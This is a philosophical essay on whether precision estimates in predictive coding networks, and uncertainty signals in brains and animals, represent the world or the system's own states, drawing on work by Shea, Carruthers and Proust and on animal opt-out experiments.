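On Lippl and colleagues' theory, a probabilistic representation has to encode uncertainty whatever its source, whether fog, darkness or a brief glimpse. It also has to help the system learn new tasks that would be harder to learn without it. The organism's second sensor fails both tests, since it detects one molecule and contributes to one response. Brains may do better. In one experiment that Walker and colleagues cite, people sorted objects by colour on some trials and by shape on others, and the same neural signal tracked their uncertainty about whichever feature mattered. Walker and colleagues say it is largely an open question whether such signals also track uncertainty regardless of its source.

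Passing all these tests would show that neural activity represents uncertainty and not merely contrast. "Representing uncertainty" can mean either representing the orientation in an uncertain way or representing that one's belief about the orientation is uncertain. Only the second is metarepresentation, because it represents a property of a belief. Which description fits may depend on where the brain encodes the uncertainty.

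Some studies assume a joint code, in which the same neurons represent the orientation and the uncertainty about it. Walker and colleagues note that if these neurons encode a whole distribution over orientations, the uncertainty is implicit in that distribution. The distribution assigns probabilities only to orientations, not to beliefs. Other studies find signals of uncertainty further from the senses, often in prefrontal or parietal cortex, in areas that need not represent the orientation at all. These signals more plausibly represent the visual belief, but they are separate from it, so at most they would support a higher-order theory, in which one state represents another.

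### Confidence in perception and in decisions

Philosophers also disagree about whether uncertainty is part of perceptual experience. Morrison, in *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, argues that experiences assign degrees of confidence, for example to the possibility that a figure is Isaac. Denison (2017) objects that perception would have to categorise the figure before it could assign a confidence, so it could do so only when the categorisation is fast and automatic. She thinks precision describes the uncertainty of experience better than confidence does.

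Neither view makes the experience about itself. If an experience assigns 70% confidence to the figure being Isaac, its accuracy depends on who the figure is. Jessie Munton, who also defends visual confidences, treats them as a relation between a visual state and its content, so on her view the confidence is not part of what the state represents.

Morrison considers most of his disagreement with Denison terminological, but one of the points he regards as substantive is whether a blurry perception of a sharp image differs intrinsically from a sharp perception of a blurry image. If the two experiences were intrinsically the same, nothing in the first would mark the blur as belonging to the perception rather than the image. An intrinsic difference could support the positive proposal, but it wouldn't be enough to establish it, because two states can differ without either representing the difference.

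Rahnev, Block, Jehee and Denison debate the format of the uncertainty. In what Rahnev and Block call strong probabilistic perception, the brain itself defines a probability distribution over possible states of the world for everything it can perceive. In the weak version, an experimenter defines the distribution for a particular task, and the system's actions depend on more than one summary of it, typically the mean and the variance. Rahnev and Block argue that the evidence supports only the weak version, which the two-sensor organism also satisfies. Jehee and Denison reply that people seem to use distributions too complex for a mean and variance to describe, although they grant that this information might be confined to perceptual circuits. Even in the strong version, the distribution covers states of the world, not states of the perceiver.

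Rahnev and Block suggest that perception instead provides a best guess plus an uncertainty. A perception of a green apple might contain "green" and "apple", each with a value for how uncertain it is. This sceptical proposal fits self-representation better than a full distribution does, because a value attached to a guess could well be about the guess. But the value could equally measure how strongly the perception favours "green" over "blue".

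Confidence in a decision is a better candidate than either. Confidence is the probability that a choice is correct, so it requires a choice, even if only a silent one, whereas certainty about a variable such as the temperature does not. Suppose a gardener believes that the temperature is 8 degrees, with a precision of 5. With that same certainty about the temperature, she has about a 99% chance of being right if she decides that it is above 7, but only about a 59% chance if she decides that it is above 7.9.

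The probability that the gardener's answer, "above 7", is correct is just the probability that the temperature is above 7. She could therefore bet sensibly without thinking about her decision, even though confidence that her answer is right concerns something she has done. The decision matters more if she remembers the 99% after forgetting the temperature, because she can't use the figure unless she knows which answer it belongs to. That would be some evidence of a state about a decision, but the confidence and the decision would still be two states.

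### What a same-order theory would require

A same-order theorist needs a single state that represents itself, and Kriegel later set demanding conditions for this. Giustina, in *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism*, explains that the self-representation must be specific, essential and non-derivative. Suppose a forecaster announces at noon on Tuesday, "All forecasts issued today are unreliable." If the announcement is a forecast, it applies to itself, but only as one of many, so it is not specific. "The forecast issued at noon on Tuesday is unreliable" is specific but not essential, because it refers to itself through a description that happens to fit. "This forecast is unreliable" refers to itself as itself, so it is also essential. But its meaning is still derivative, because it depends on how people interpret English, whereas Kriegel holds that a thought has its content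 without anyone interpreting it.

A width does not obviously meet any of these conditions. The number 5 does not single out a belief, because every reading from the same thermometer produces it. The claim that the temperature is between 7.1 and 8.9 does not refer to the belief. When an experimenter defines the distribution, as in weak probabilistic perception, the width may have content only under the experimenter's interpretation.

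The best reply for the positive side draws on another part of Kriegel's work. He distinguishes a sum of parts from a complex, whose parts have to be connected in a particular way for the whole to exist. A molecule is a complex, because separating its atoms destroys it. Kriegel proposes that a conscious state is a complex in which a real psychological process has integrated a perception with an awareness of that perception. He also suggests that one part can represent the whole by representing the other part, as a picture of a cabinet's front door can represent the cabinet.

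In a posterior belief, the parts would be the estimate and its precision, which jointly affect how the belief responds to new evidence. Suppose the temperature has not changed and the next reading is 12 with a precision of 4. An estimate of 8 with a precision of 5 moves to about 9.8, while the same estimate with a precision of 1 moves to 11.2. The precision also applies only to this estimate, which makes it somewhat specific.

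But two parts can work together without one representing the other. A spring's stiffness does not represent its resting length, even though the two jointly determine how the spring responds to a pull. Kriegel's problem about causation also remains, because in the linear-Gaussian case the estimate does not influence its precision.

The reply would be more convincing for a system whose precision depended on how its own inference had gone. Suppose a network lowered the precision of its temperature estimate whenever inference was interrupted before the estimate had settled, even with the same evidence about the temperature. The lower precision would then carry information about the state of the estimate, and it would be mistaken if the estimate had already settled.

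## What an estimate of reliability is about: the world or the system's signals

The prediction errors that follow an estimate of sensory precision can show that it was too high or too low. The estimate can therefore be wrong, which is one test for being a representation, but it is not obvious what it would be wrong about.

### Fog and a faulty chip

Suppose a predictive coding network predicts the brightness readings from a security camera pointed at a white gate. One morning, drifting fog scatters the readings around the prediction with a variance of 4. On another, the air is clear, but a faulty chip adds noise with the same variance. Assume that neither changes the average reading. The best sensory precision is 0.25 on both mornings, because it depends only on the average squared error. At that precision, the second-order error averages zero whether fog or the chip causes the noise.

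The network therefore computes the same number on both mornings and uses it in the same way, to reduce how much surprising readings change its estimate. The number could mean "the scene is variable", a first-order content that is false on the morning of the faulty chip. It could also mean "my signal is poor", which is false in the fog if the camera accurately records the light that reaches it. A theory of content should explain which interpretation is right, or why neither is.

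### What the precision correlates with

Informational theories hold that a state represents whatever it correlates with in the right way. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, examine a version that they draw from the psychologist Marius Usher. On this version, a state R represents a cause S if two conditions hold:

P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other cause S′,

P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other representation R′.

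The cause S has to make the representation R more probable than any other cause does, and R has to make S more probable than any other representation does.

Suppose the camera's network estimates a low precision on 90% of foggy mornings, on 90% of mornings with a faulty chip, and at no other time. Fog and the fault both meet the second condition, because a low precision makes each of them more probable than a high one does. But neither meets the first, because they are tied at 90%. A run of large errors could meet both conditions, since fog and faults lower the precision only by causing such errors. If a low precision follows 95% of these runs, the theory implies that the low precision represents large errors.

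Sebastián and Artiga argue that theories of this kind produce such results too easily, so this one supports the positive proposal less than it seems to. Their example is a visual state that represents a red moving object. The brain forms this state partly from a simpler one that represents motion. The simpler state may predict the visual state better than the object does, because the brain sometimes mistakes a still object for a moving one. The theory would then imply that seeing a red ball roll past represents an earlier stage of vision. They also describe environments in which the theory would have the opposite fault, implying that the belief that one is seeing red represents red things.

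In a published comment on Sebastián and Artiga, the philosopher Rosa Cao replies that vision reaches the same high-level state from many different intermediate ones as the lighting and viewing angle change, so the object can predict the high-level state better than any of the intermediate states can. This is a good reply for the red ball, but it does not show that a precision estimate represents something in the world. Many different sequences of errors lead to a precision of 0.25. These sequences share the same average error size, but they need not have any object or condition in common.

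The result changes if the network computes precision from its estimate of its surroundings, as Granier and colleagues' network does. It could recognise fog from the uniform grey of the image and lower the precision before any large error occurred. If a faulty chip leaves no recognisable sign in the image, low precision would correlate better with fog than with the fault. The same precision could therefore have different content in two networks that compute it differently.

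In Brian Skyrms's informational theory, a low precision can be about both the fog and the fault. The theory identifies a signal's content with a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each state. Suppose there is fog on 20% of mornings and a faulty chip on 2%, never both together. A low precision raises these probabilities to about 91% and 9%. Skyrms measures each change by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is about 2.2 in both cases, so the precision carries as much information about the chip as about the fog. Cao accepts that a signal can have several contents at once. But the list doesn't determine whether the network has made a mistake when its precision is low and there is no fog.

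### What the precision is for

On teleological theories, what a state is supposed to do usually depends on its history. If engineers trained the network in a foggy harbour with undamaged chips, the training preserved low precisions because they helped with fog. A low precision would then mean that the scene is variable, and one caused by a failing chip would be a false alarm, though a useful one. In an identical network trained in a desert with worn chips, the precisions would be about the network's signal. If the training included both conditions, the history doesn't favour either content. The training objective doesn't either, since minimising the energy rewards a match between the precision and the size of the errors, whatever produced them. Sebastián and Artiga anticipate this difficulty when they note that someone who adds functions to an informational theory still has to explain why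 a state's function is to carry information about a stimulus and not about another state.

How the system currently uses its precision estimate can help more in deciding what the estimate is about. Suppose the system turns on a fog lamp whenever precision is low. The lamp helps only in fog. If it comes on because the chip is faulty, a natural explanation of the failure is that the system misrepresented the weather. If the system instead called an engineer whenever precision was low, the mistake would be low precision caused by fog. The philosopher Nicholas Shea relies on explanations of this form, in which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure.

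So far the network uses precision only to discount readings, and whether this is right depends on its task. To estimate the colour of the gate, it should discount surprising readings on both mornings. But if its task is to estimate how much light reaches the lens, it should discount them only when the chip is faulty and follow them in fog, because then the light really does change.

A more telling test is whether the system's distrust follows the scene or the camera. Suppose the camera turns away from the gate towards a well-lit corridor. If the precision was about the fog, it should rise at once, but if it was about the signal, it should stay low. A second camera beside the first would provide another test, since fog should lower the precision of both and a faulty chip the precision of only one. Two cameras would also allow the network to separate the two kinds of variance. Let s be the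 variation in the light that reaches both cameras, and n₁ and n₂ the independent noise in each. The readings then vary as x₁ = s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂, so

Cov(x₁, x₂) = Var(s),  Var(x₁) − Cov(x₁, x₂) = Var(n₁).

If the chips are otherwise noiseless, the covariance is 4 and the remainder 0 in the fog, while the covariance is 0 and the remainder 4 when the first chip is faulty. A network that computed both, and used the covariance to decide about the lamp and the remainder to decide about repairs, would have one estimate about the scene and another about its signal. A network with a single precision has neither estimate.

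### Shea on reward prediction errors

An estimate about the signal might still not be a metarepresentation, because a signal is also a physical thing. "The chip's voltage fluctuates" is about hardware, just as a battery reading is. Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, proposes that a state is a metarepresentation if its correctness condition concerns the content of another representation, not just some other property of it. Remarking that the price on a tag has gone up since last week meets this criterion, but remarking that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer doesn't.

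Shea applies the criterion to the signals that the brain uses to learn about rewards. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of juice about a second after a light or sound. The neurons fired more when juice arrived without warning. When the cue came first, they responded to the cue and not to the juice, and if the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped. The standard interpretation is that these neurons signal the difference between the reward the animal receives and the reward it expected.

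Shea starts with an agent that has a first-order representation of the average reward for some action. The error signal varies with the difference between the expected and current reward, and the brain uses it to raise or lower the expectation in proportion. He concludes that the signal has both an indicative content, that the content of the expectation differs from the current feedback by a certain amount, and an imperative content, to revise the expectation accordingly. Neither content requires the agent to have a concept of representation.

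A sceptic could argue instead that the signal has a first-order content, such as "this reward was better than average". Shea's test for such cases, as Cao describes it, is to ask which correlation helps the system perform its task, by considering cases where only one of them holds. Suppose a monkey expects 5 drops of juice for pressing a lever, but the true average is 8, and 8 drops arrive. The error is +3. The reward was not better than average, so the first-order content is false, yet the signal correctly raises an expectation that was too low. If the monkey had already expected 8 drops, the same reward would have produced no error and no revision. The signal helps because it correlates with a shortfall in the expectation, so here the test supports Shea's view.

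One objection comes from Proust (2019), who holds that metarepresentation requires concepts, including a concept of oneself, and that a system can monitor and control its own cognitive activity without any second-order representation. This is partly a dispute about the word "metarepresentation", since Shea's criterion is deliberately less demanding. A more serious objection is that the error might have no content at all and merely adjust the expectation, as a float valve adjusts the water in a tank. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a state that shapes a system's behaviour a representation, and Shea's appeal to imperative content needs an answer. The float valve responds to a difference between two levels that represent nothing, whereas in the monkey at least the expected reward plausibly represents something.

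### From reward errors to precision

Shea's argument carries over well to ordinary prediction errors in perception. If the network predicts a brightness of 50 and the reading is 54, the error is +4, but if it had predicted 54, the same reading would have produced no error. The error depends on the content of a prediction, and the network uses the error to revise the estimate behind that prediction. Anyone who accepts Shea's conclusion about dopamine should probably accept it here too. Even then, the error would represent a separate state, the estimate, rather than itself.

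The argument fits precision less well, because a sensory precision of 0.25 is not a comparison between a prediction and an outcome. It doesn't show whether the prediction of 50 was too high or too low, and the network doesn't use it alone to correct that prediction. The precision could have been the same if the network had predicted 70.

The positive side can reply that precision does depend on what the network predicts when its predictions are systematically wrong. If the readings have a variance of σ² and the prediction is off by b on average, then

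average squared error = σ² + b².

Suppose the readings average 53 with a variance of 4, but the network keeps predicting 50. The average squared error is 4 + 9 = 13, so the precision falls to about 0.08, although neither the scene nor the chip has become more variable. This precision accurately reflects how well the predictions fit, even though it implies too high a variance for the readings. The lower value is sensible because a network that misjudges how a white gate looks should rely less on brightness to identify what it is looking at.

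For the gate, a deflationist can still describe the content without mentioning a prediction, as "readings typically fall this far from 50". But if the network uses the same precision when it predicts 20 for the hedge and 70 for the sky, no single brightness fits the description. The simplest general description is then that readings typically fall this far from whatever the network predicts, which mentions the content of other representations. This partly supports the positive proposal, though only for networks that share a precision across many predictions. Where the predictions are right on average, the variance of the readings describes the same facts.

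Second-order errors look more like Shea's case than precision does. They compare the expected variance with what actually happened, and the network uses them to revise the precision in the right direction. If precision is a representation, a second-order error plausibly represents how far precision's content is from the evidence, which would make the error a metarepresentation even if precision were only about fog. If precision is a setting with no content, the second-order error has nothing to metarepresent. But in Granier and colleagues' network, the same error also helps to decide whether a point belongs to the narrow or the wide class, so it serves as evidence about the world too.

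### Estimates of one's own uncertainty

Some psychologists treat estimates of uncertainty as higher-order from the outset. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, propose that the brain performs Bayesian inference twice, first to estimate the state of the world and then to estimate the uncertainty in that first estimate:

p(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ p(estimate | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty).

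The "uncertainty" is the actual uncertainty of the first-order representation, and the "estimate" is a higher-order measurement of it, which may be inaccurate. On their proposal, the brain has three kinds of higher-order representation. A likelihood-like one estimates how unreliable the first-order representation currently is. A prior-like one holds the brain's learned expectations about such unreliability, and a posterior-like one combines the two and underlies reports of confidence. In the camera example, the likelihood would correspond to the scatter of the last few readings, the prior to the usual scatter on such mornings, and the posterior to a compromise between the two. Granier and colleagues' precision is closest to the prior, because the network computes it from context before comparing the prediction with the input.

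Peters and Azimi Asrari are strict about what counts as evidence for these states. They think that when uncertainty decoded from people's visual cortex predicts those people's decisions, this shows only that first-order uncertainty affects decisions, as it would in any Bayesian system. To show that people also estimate this uncertainty, an experiment would have to separate the actual uncertainty from the person's estimate of it.

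Peters and Azimi Asrari summarise a 2022 study in which Winter and Peters proposed that the visual system has learned how much noise to expect at the centre of vision and in the periphery. In their model, accurate expectations produced no bias in people's judgements of their own perception, but simple errors in these expectations could explain why confidence sometimes does not match accuracy across the visual field, and how this mismatch changes with attention.

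Peripheral vision is more like the faulty chip than the fog. When someone moves her eyes, the blur moves with them, and an object that was blurred becomes sharp when she looks directly at it. So it is hard to interpret an expectation tied to a position in the visual field as being about the scene. It could still be about the eye, which is part of the body, rather than about a visual representation.

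The bias that such expectations should explain also varies between tasks. Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021), in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, showed people striped patterns at the centre and in the periphery, and asked which judgement of orientation was more likely to be correct. People were underconfident about the periphery and needed stronger evidence there before they trusted both judgements equally. Earlier studies had found overconfidence in detection tasks, and Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025), in *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, found it when people had to recognise whole scenes such as beaches and forests. A single mistaken belief that the periphery is sharper than it is would not explain both results. If learned expectations are responsible, they probably differ from task to task.

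### Learning what precision to expect

In *Meta-beliefs about the senses*, Olawole-Scott directly tested whether people learn to expect a certain precision. In her first experiment, 34 people judged whether clouds of dots were moving left or right. The dots' colour predicted whether the cloud would be weak, with 4% of the dots moving together, or strong, with 52%. After 160 training trials, people completed 400 test trials, half of which paired the same colours with medium clouds (28%). People were confident in 71% of their decisions about medium clouds when the colour predicted a strong cloud and 64% when it predicted a weak one, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. In a second experiment, with 34 new people and harder medium clouds (16%), they were confident in 46% and 42% of these decisions, respectively.

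These people might simply have learned that they do better with blue dots than with green ones. A third experiment therefore asked 62 people to rate how clear the medium clouds were, without deciding on a direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.60 when they expected strong motion and 0.58 when they expected weak motion. The effect is small but was statistically reliable. Olawole-Scott modelled it with the rule

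inferred strength = w × expected strength + (1 − w) × observed strength,

where each inference becomes the expectation for the next cloud of that colour. If w were 0.3, a cloud with 28% of its dots moving together would seem like one with about 35% to someone who expected 52%, and about 21% to someone who expected 4%. The size of the bias that the model produced for each person correlated at 0.73 with the bias that person actually showed.

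In a brain-imaging experiment with 30 people, Olawole-Scott trained a classifier to tell strong from weak motion using activity in the insula, a region associated with monitoring uncertainty. The classifier was right 54.3% of the time when the strength was unexpected and 49.9% when it was expected; guessing would be right 50% of the time. She suggests the insula may signal "precision prediction errors", which would resemble second-order errors. The evidence for this is slight, because the difference was small and the cues no longer had a significant effect on clarity ratings inside the scanner.

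A deflationist can accept all these results. The experiments varied the proportion of dots that moved together, which is a property of the display, and the participants' eyesight was equally good in both conditions. People may have learned that blue clouds move more coherently, just as they might learn that blue berries are sweeter. That would be enough for the model to apply, because its variables are the observed and expected strength of the motion, and none of them represents noise in the observer. Olawole-Scott calls estimates of perceptual precision metarepresentational because they represent uncertainty about the perceptual world. But a representation of an uncertain world need not be about another representation. She also notes that clarity ratings are about the stimulus, whereas confidence ratings are about the person making the decision.

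Misplaced confidence can also arise without a false belief about oneself. *Variance misperception explains illusions of confidence in simple perceptual decisions* (2014) reports that people were more confident about less reliable stimuli, even though they judged them less accurately. It attributes this overconfidence to reduced sensitivity to how variable the stimuli were. Underestimating that variability is a mistake about the world, and it can make someone overconfident in her decision.

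A better experiment could build on Olawole-Scott's own example, in which someone who puts on the wrong glasses may expect to see clearly and so trust her blurred vision too much. An experimenter could keep the display constant and use a cue to predict whether a lens in front of the eye will be clear or cloudy. If people then expected less clarity from everything they saw through the cloudy lens, including unfamiliar objects, but expected no less when they touched the same objects, their expectation would be tied to their vision rather than to the scene.

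### The case for indeterminate content

For the network with one camera and one precision, there may be no fact about whether its precision concerns the scene or the signal. The precision correlates equally well with both, training may have included changes in both, and the network responds to either change in the same way. Choosing one interpretation would then not help explain how the network succeeds or fails.

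The precision might still have a less specific content, roughly "readings will miss the predictions by about this much". That content is true both in the fog and with the faulty chip, and false if the variance is really 1. Having it is enough to make the precision a representation, but not enough for the network to distinguish a variable world from a poor signal. Similarly, a person can expect a delivery to be late without having a view on whether the traffic or the driver will be to blame.

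More elaborate systems could have estimates with narrower content. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, propose that feelings such as confidence, or having a word on the tip of one's tongue, arise when the brain uses changes in the body to predict how quickly a mental process will reduce its prediction error. Someone who feels that she is about to remember a name can be wrong even when her senses are working perfectly and she is right about everything in front of her. Her mistake is about the progress of her own attempt to remember, so neither fog nor a faulty chip would explain it.

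## First-order explanations of uncertainty monitoring in animals, applied to precision

Some animals behave differently when they are likely to be wrong, and comparative psychologists have long argued about whether this shows that the animals represent their own uncertainty. Those who think it does credit the animals with metacognition, or cognition about one's own cognition. The question about precision is much like this one, and much of the case against metacognition in these animals also applies to predictive coding networks.

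### Declining a hard test

Animals cannot say that they are unsure, so experimenters let them decline a test. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, describe an experiment by Robert Hampton in which a rhesus monkey saw a clip-art image on a touchscreen and then waited for up to 200 seconds. On two-thirds of the trials it could then take or decline a memory test, and on the rest it had to take it. The test was to pick out the image it had seen. The monkey got a peanut for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it declined, it always got an ordinary food pellet, which it liked less than a peanut.

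One monkey declined tests more often after longer delays. It was also more accurate on tests it had chosen than on tests it had to take, especially after long delays. A monkey that merely disliked long delays would not show this difference in accuracy, because at any given delay the tests it declined would be no harder than the ones it took.

Foote and Crystal found both patterns in three rats. Each rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds, then either declined the test or pressed one lever for "short" or another for "long". It earned six pellets if it was right, none if it was wrong, and three if it declined. A rat that takes the test and guesses also earns three pellets on average, so an unsure rat has no reason to decline unless it prefers a sure reward to a gamble. Any explanation of the rats' choices must therefore include some attitude to risk, and the dispute is about whether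 it must include anything else.

Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) extended the behaviour to another bird in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*. They hid a jay's favourite food under one of two red cups and shuffled the cups, once on easy trials and three or four times on hard ones. The jay could lift a red cup or a blue one that always covered its second-favourite food. Three of the seven jays chose the blue cup on 71% to 75% of hard trials, and were right 80% to 83% of the time when they chose a red one. The other four opted out less and did not do significantly better than chance. But the jays were never forced to choose a red cup, so the three successful birds may have skipped the trials they would have failed, or they may have been better at following the cups. Their accuracy on hard trials is also based on only about a dozen choices per bird.

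### Conditioned responses

The simplest explanation of opting out is that the animal has learned tendencies to respond. J. David Smith and colleagues, who defend animal metacognition, published a model of this kind in 2008, in which each response has a strength and the animal makes the strongest one. Suppose a monkey has to classify displays of dots as sparse or dense and can skip a trial by choosing "?". If x is the monkey's impression of the density on a scale from 0 to 60, "sparse" might have a strength of exp(−x/10) and "dense" a strength of exp(−(60 − x)/10). If "?" has a constant strength of 0.06 because it has sometimes led to rewards, the monkey chooses it whenever x is between about 28 and 32.

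The model also explains why monkeys do better on tests they choose to take than on tests they are forced to take. The same display produces a slightly different impression each time, and errors are most common when the impression falls near the middle. The model selects "?" on those trials. But a monkey that felt unsure between 28 and 32, and declined for that reason, would make the same choices. The model's good fit to the data therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, so experimenters have tried to remove the rewards and cues on which conditioning depends.

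In one experiment, Michael Beran and colleagues had monkeys judge whether a display contained more or fewer circles than a central number. Choosing "?" led straight to the next trial, without food or a hint. Crystal and Foote reply that "?" was still rewarded indirectly, because it avoided the 20-second wait that followed a wrong answer. In their simulation, food earned per minute was highest when "?" had an intermediate strength. The monkeys had also earned food in earlier experiments by moving the joystick in the direction that now selected "?".

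Smith and colleagues then delayed the feedback. Their monkeys classified four displays before receiving any rewards or penalties, and then received all the rewards before any penalties, so they could not easily connect an outcome with the display that had led to it. One monkey still chose "?" most often near the middle of the scale. Crystal and Foote answer that the monkeys had nonetheless learned to tell sparse from dense, so the strengths of those two responses must have fallen towards the middle, where an old habit of moving the joystick down could explain the "?" choices. They give a similar answer to one of Hampton's tests, in which monkeys declined when he had shown them no image to remember. The memory of the previous trial's image, they argue, would by then have faded enough for declining to be the strongest response.

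Transfer to new tasks is harder for the conditioning account to explain. Brown, in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, reports that monkeys transferred their use of the decline response from perceptual tests to memory tests, including one in which they had to decide before the test appeared. She considers this provisional evidence that they used a private cue, such as uncertainty, that is common to both kinds of task. A learned aversion to medium-density displays could not explain this transfer. A general tendency to decline could, but that explanation is hard to test because one could derive such a tendency from the reward history of almost any experienced laboratory animal.

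Capuchin monkeys provide a clearer objection. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues point out in *Metacognition is prior* (2009) that capuchins easily learned to give a "middle" response to displays of medium density, but almost never used the uncertainty response in a matched task, even though they had the history of rewards that the conditioning account requires. Since capuchins have ample first-order psychology, Couchman and colleagues infer that opting out depends on something else.

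### Risk without self-representation

Peter Carruthers agrees that conditioning does not explain the data, but he does not conclude that the monkeys represent their uncertainty. In *Comparative Metacognition* (2019), Carruthers and Williams propose that an animal imagines each available action, anticipates its result, and feels good or bad about it. When the display is hard to classify, both "sparse" and "dense" seem likely to end in a boring wait, so skipping the trial looks better.

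On this account, the monkey opts out because it is uncertain, but it need not represent its own uncertainty. It expects that pressing "dense" probably won't bring food, and whether this expectation is true depends on how likely food is, not on the monkey's state of mind. Similarly, the gardener could bet on the temperature without thinking about her own belief.

Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins fail to opt out because they are less sensitive to risk than macaques. In the original task, a capuchin that guessed would be right half the time. Beran and colleagues later had capuchins choose among six items, which reduced the success rate of guessing to about 17%, and the capuchins began to opt out when it was useful. This result removes the main support for Couchman and colleagues' inference. It does not refute metacognition in capuchins, because an animal could monitor its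 uncertainty and still ignore it when little is at stake.

Carruthers had proposed that animals look for more information when a decision is close because a mechanism prevents action when two competing plans are almost equally strong. Couchman and colleagues also object that a mechanism which assesses the outputs of first-order cognition is already second-order. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers answers this kind of objection by separating control from representation. Attention and working memory control other processes, but a process can be above another in a hierarchy without representing it. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a particular controlling state also represents what it controls.

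Carruthers also predicted that people who have difficulty attributing mental states would still opt out normally, even if they were poor at judging their own uncertainty. As Carruthers and Williams report, Nicholson and others tested this in 2019 with autistic and non-autistic adults. Everyone did an opt-out task modelled on those used with animals, and a task in which they rated their confidence. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the first task but worse on the second. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups, and skill at attributing mental states to others was related only to performance on the confidence-rating task.

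These results count against the idea that opting out uses the same ability as human confidence judgements. They are weaker evidence that opting out uses no metacognition at all, since Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that there could be two separate metacognitive abilities. They think there is now little reason to believe in two abilities, partly because human metacognition develops late and is not very accurate, which would be surprising if it had a long evolutionary history. The claim about late development is now less secure, because *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) argues that children of that age can explicitly judge their own cognition if the experimenter asks in a suitable way.

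### Metacognition without a model of the mind

Joëlle Proust argues that monitoring one's own cognition doesn't require metarepresentation, and that animals have what she calls procedural metacognition. On her account, the brain monitors features of its own processing, such as how quickly an answer comes, and learns which ones have been associated with success. These cues produce a feeling of confidence or difficulty, which the animal uses to decide whether to continue. The animal learns from internal feedback as well as food rewards, gradually adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right.

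Proust cites an experiment in which rats identified the stronger of two odours in a mixture and then had to wait several seconds for any reward, though they could give up and start again during the wait. The activity of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, predicted whether the choice had been correct, and the rats tended to abandon the doubtful trials. The same mixture could lead to a correct choice on one trial and an error on another, with different levels of confidence, so a fixed association between the odour and the reward cannot explain the result.

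A first-order explanation doesn't have to rely on that association alone, though. Because the rat's senses are noisy, the same mixture may smell clearly of one odour on one trial and nearly balanced on the next. The rat will mostly err after nearly balanced impressions, which also give it less reason to expect a reward. Proust's case is stronger where confidence depends on how the processing went and not just on what it indicated about the odour.

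Proust also describes monkeys that collected tokens for correct answers and lost all of them after an error. Before answering, they could cash in their tokens, but then they had to wait. They cashed in mainly when they were uncertain. Proust interprets this as combining subjective uncertainty with expected reward, but the risk account predicts the same behavior. With a 30% chance of error, a monkey that answers without cashing in loses an average of 0.3 tokens if it holds one and 1.2 if it holds four. Both figures depend only on the chance of error and the number of tokens.

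In 2022, Carruthers and Williams themselves defended a limited kind of metacognition in animals. They distinguished model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simplified model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents a mental state or process without such a model. They still denied that the usual behavioural tests show model-based metacognition. But they now argued that curiosity, and the signals that follow a failed memory search, involve representations with the content "unknown". They also argued that animals decide how much mental effort to exert using a signal that represents how heavily their executive resources are engaged.

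This limits what their earlier argument can show. In 2019 they explained curiosity as a first-order attitude toward a question, such as where the food is, with no representation of the animal's own ignorance. If curiosity instead involves the content "unknown", an animal with no theory of its own mind may still represent something about its own cognitive state. Failing to find a model of the mind therefore does not rule out simpler self-representation. The first-order explanation of opting out still holds, because it depends on what the task requires, not on whether animals have any metacognition.

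### The parallel argument about precision

One can construct a first-order argument about precision weighting from the argument about animals:

1. An animal that opts out, like a network that weights errors by precision, behaves differently when its evidence is less reliable.
2. Degrees of belief about the world, together with the expected gains and losses of each action, are enough to explain why the animal opts out.
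3. Degrees of belief about the world, together with expected gains and losses where the network acts, are also enough to explain what the network does with precision.
4. Behaviour that can be explained without a representation of one's own state is not evidence for such a representation.
5. Precision weighting is therefore not evidence that the network represents its own state.

A calculation supports the third premise. Suppose a network must decide whether a noise lasted longer than 5 seconds. It gets six pellets for a correct answer, none for an error and four for declining. It estimates the duration at 5.2 seconds. If the posterior precision is 25, the probability that the noise lasted longer than 5 seconds is about 84%, so the network should answer "long", which yields about 5.0 pellets on average. If the precision is 4, the probability is about 66% and answering yields about 3.9 pellets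 on average, so the network should decline. The decision changes because of precision alone, yet the calculation uses only probabilities for the noise's duration and the value of the pellets.

According to Space Daily (2026), chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary abandoned a choice when they saw stronger evidence against it. They may have needed only to register which option had stronger evidence, not to represent the belief they were giving up. *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* (2025) reports that animals combine recent observations with longer-term averages to track how uncertain their environment is. Meta-uncertainty is uncertainty about how uncertain the environment is. An animal can represent how unpredictably a patch yields food, and how sure it is of that, using only variables that describe the patch.

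Both sides of the animal debate have also denied that processes like precision weighting are metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams note that attention modulates perception, but that nobody regards it as metacognition. If attention is the adjustment of precision, as Feldman and Friston proposed, then adjusting precision should not count as metacognition either. Proust, who defends animal metacognition, says that the brain automatically combines information from the senses according to its reliability, below the level of the whole animal. For her, metacognition begins when feelings about a cognitive activity guide what the animal does next.

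Neither remark settles what precision is about. A defender of the positive proposal could reply that attention is metacognitive if it works by estimating the reliability of perceptual signals, and that the consensus predates this theory of attention. Proust's distinction concerns which processes the whole animal can use, but a state deep inside the visual system could represent another state even if the animal never feels anything as a result.

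### Where the analogy fails

The fourth premise is more persuasive for animals than for networks. When a monkey presses "?", a psychologist can reasonably decline to postulate an additional internal state that the behaviour does not require. In a predictive coding network, the designer put the precision there, so nobody has to postulate it. The question is what the precision represents, and an argument against postulating unnecessary states does not answer that.

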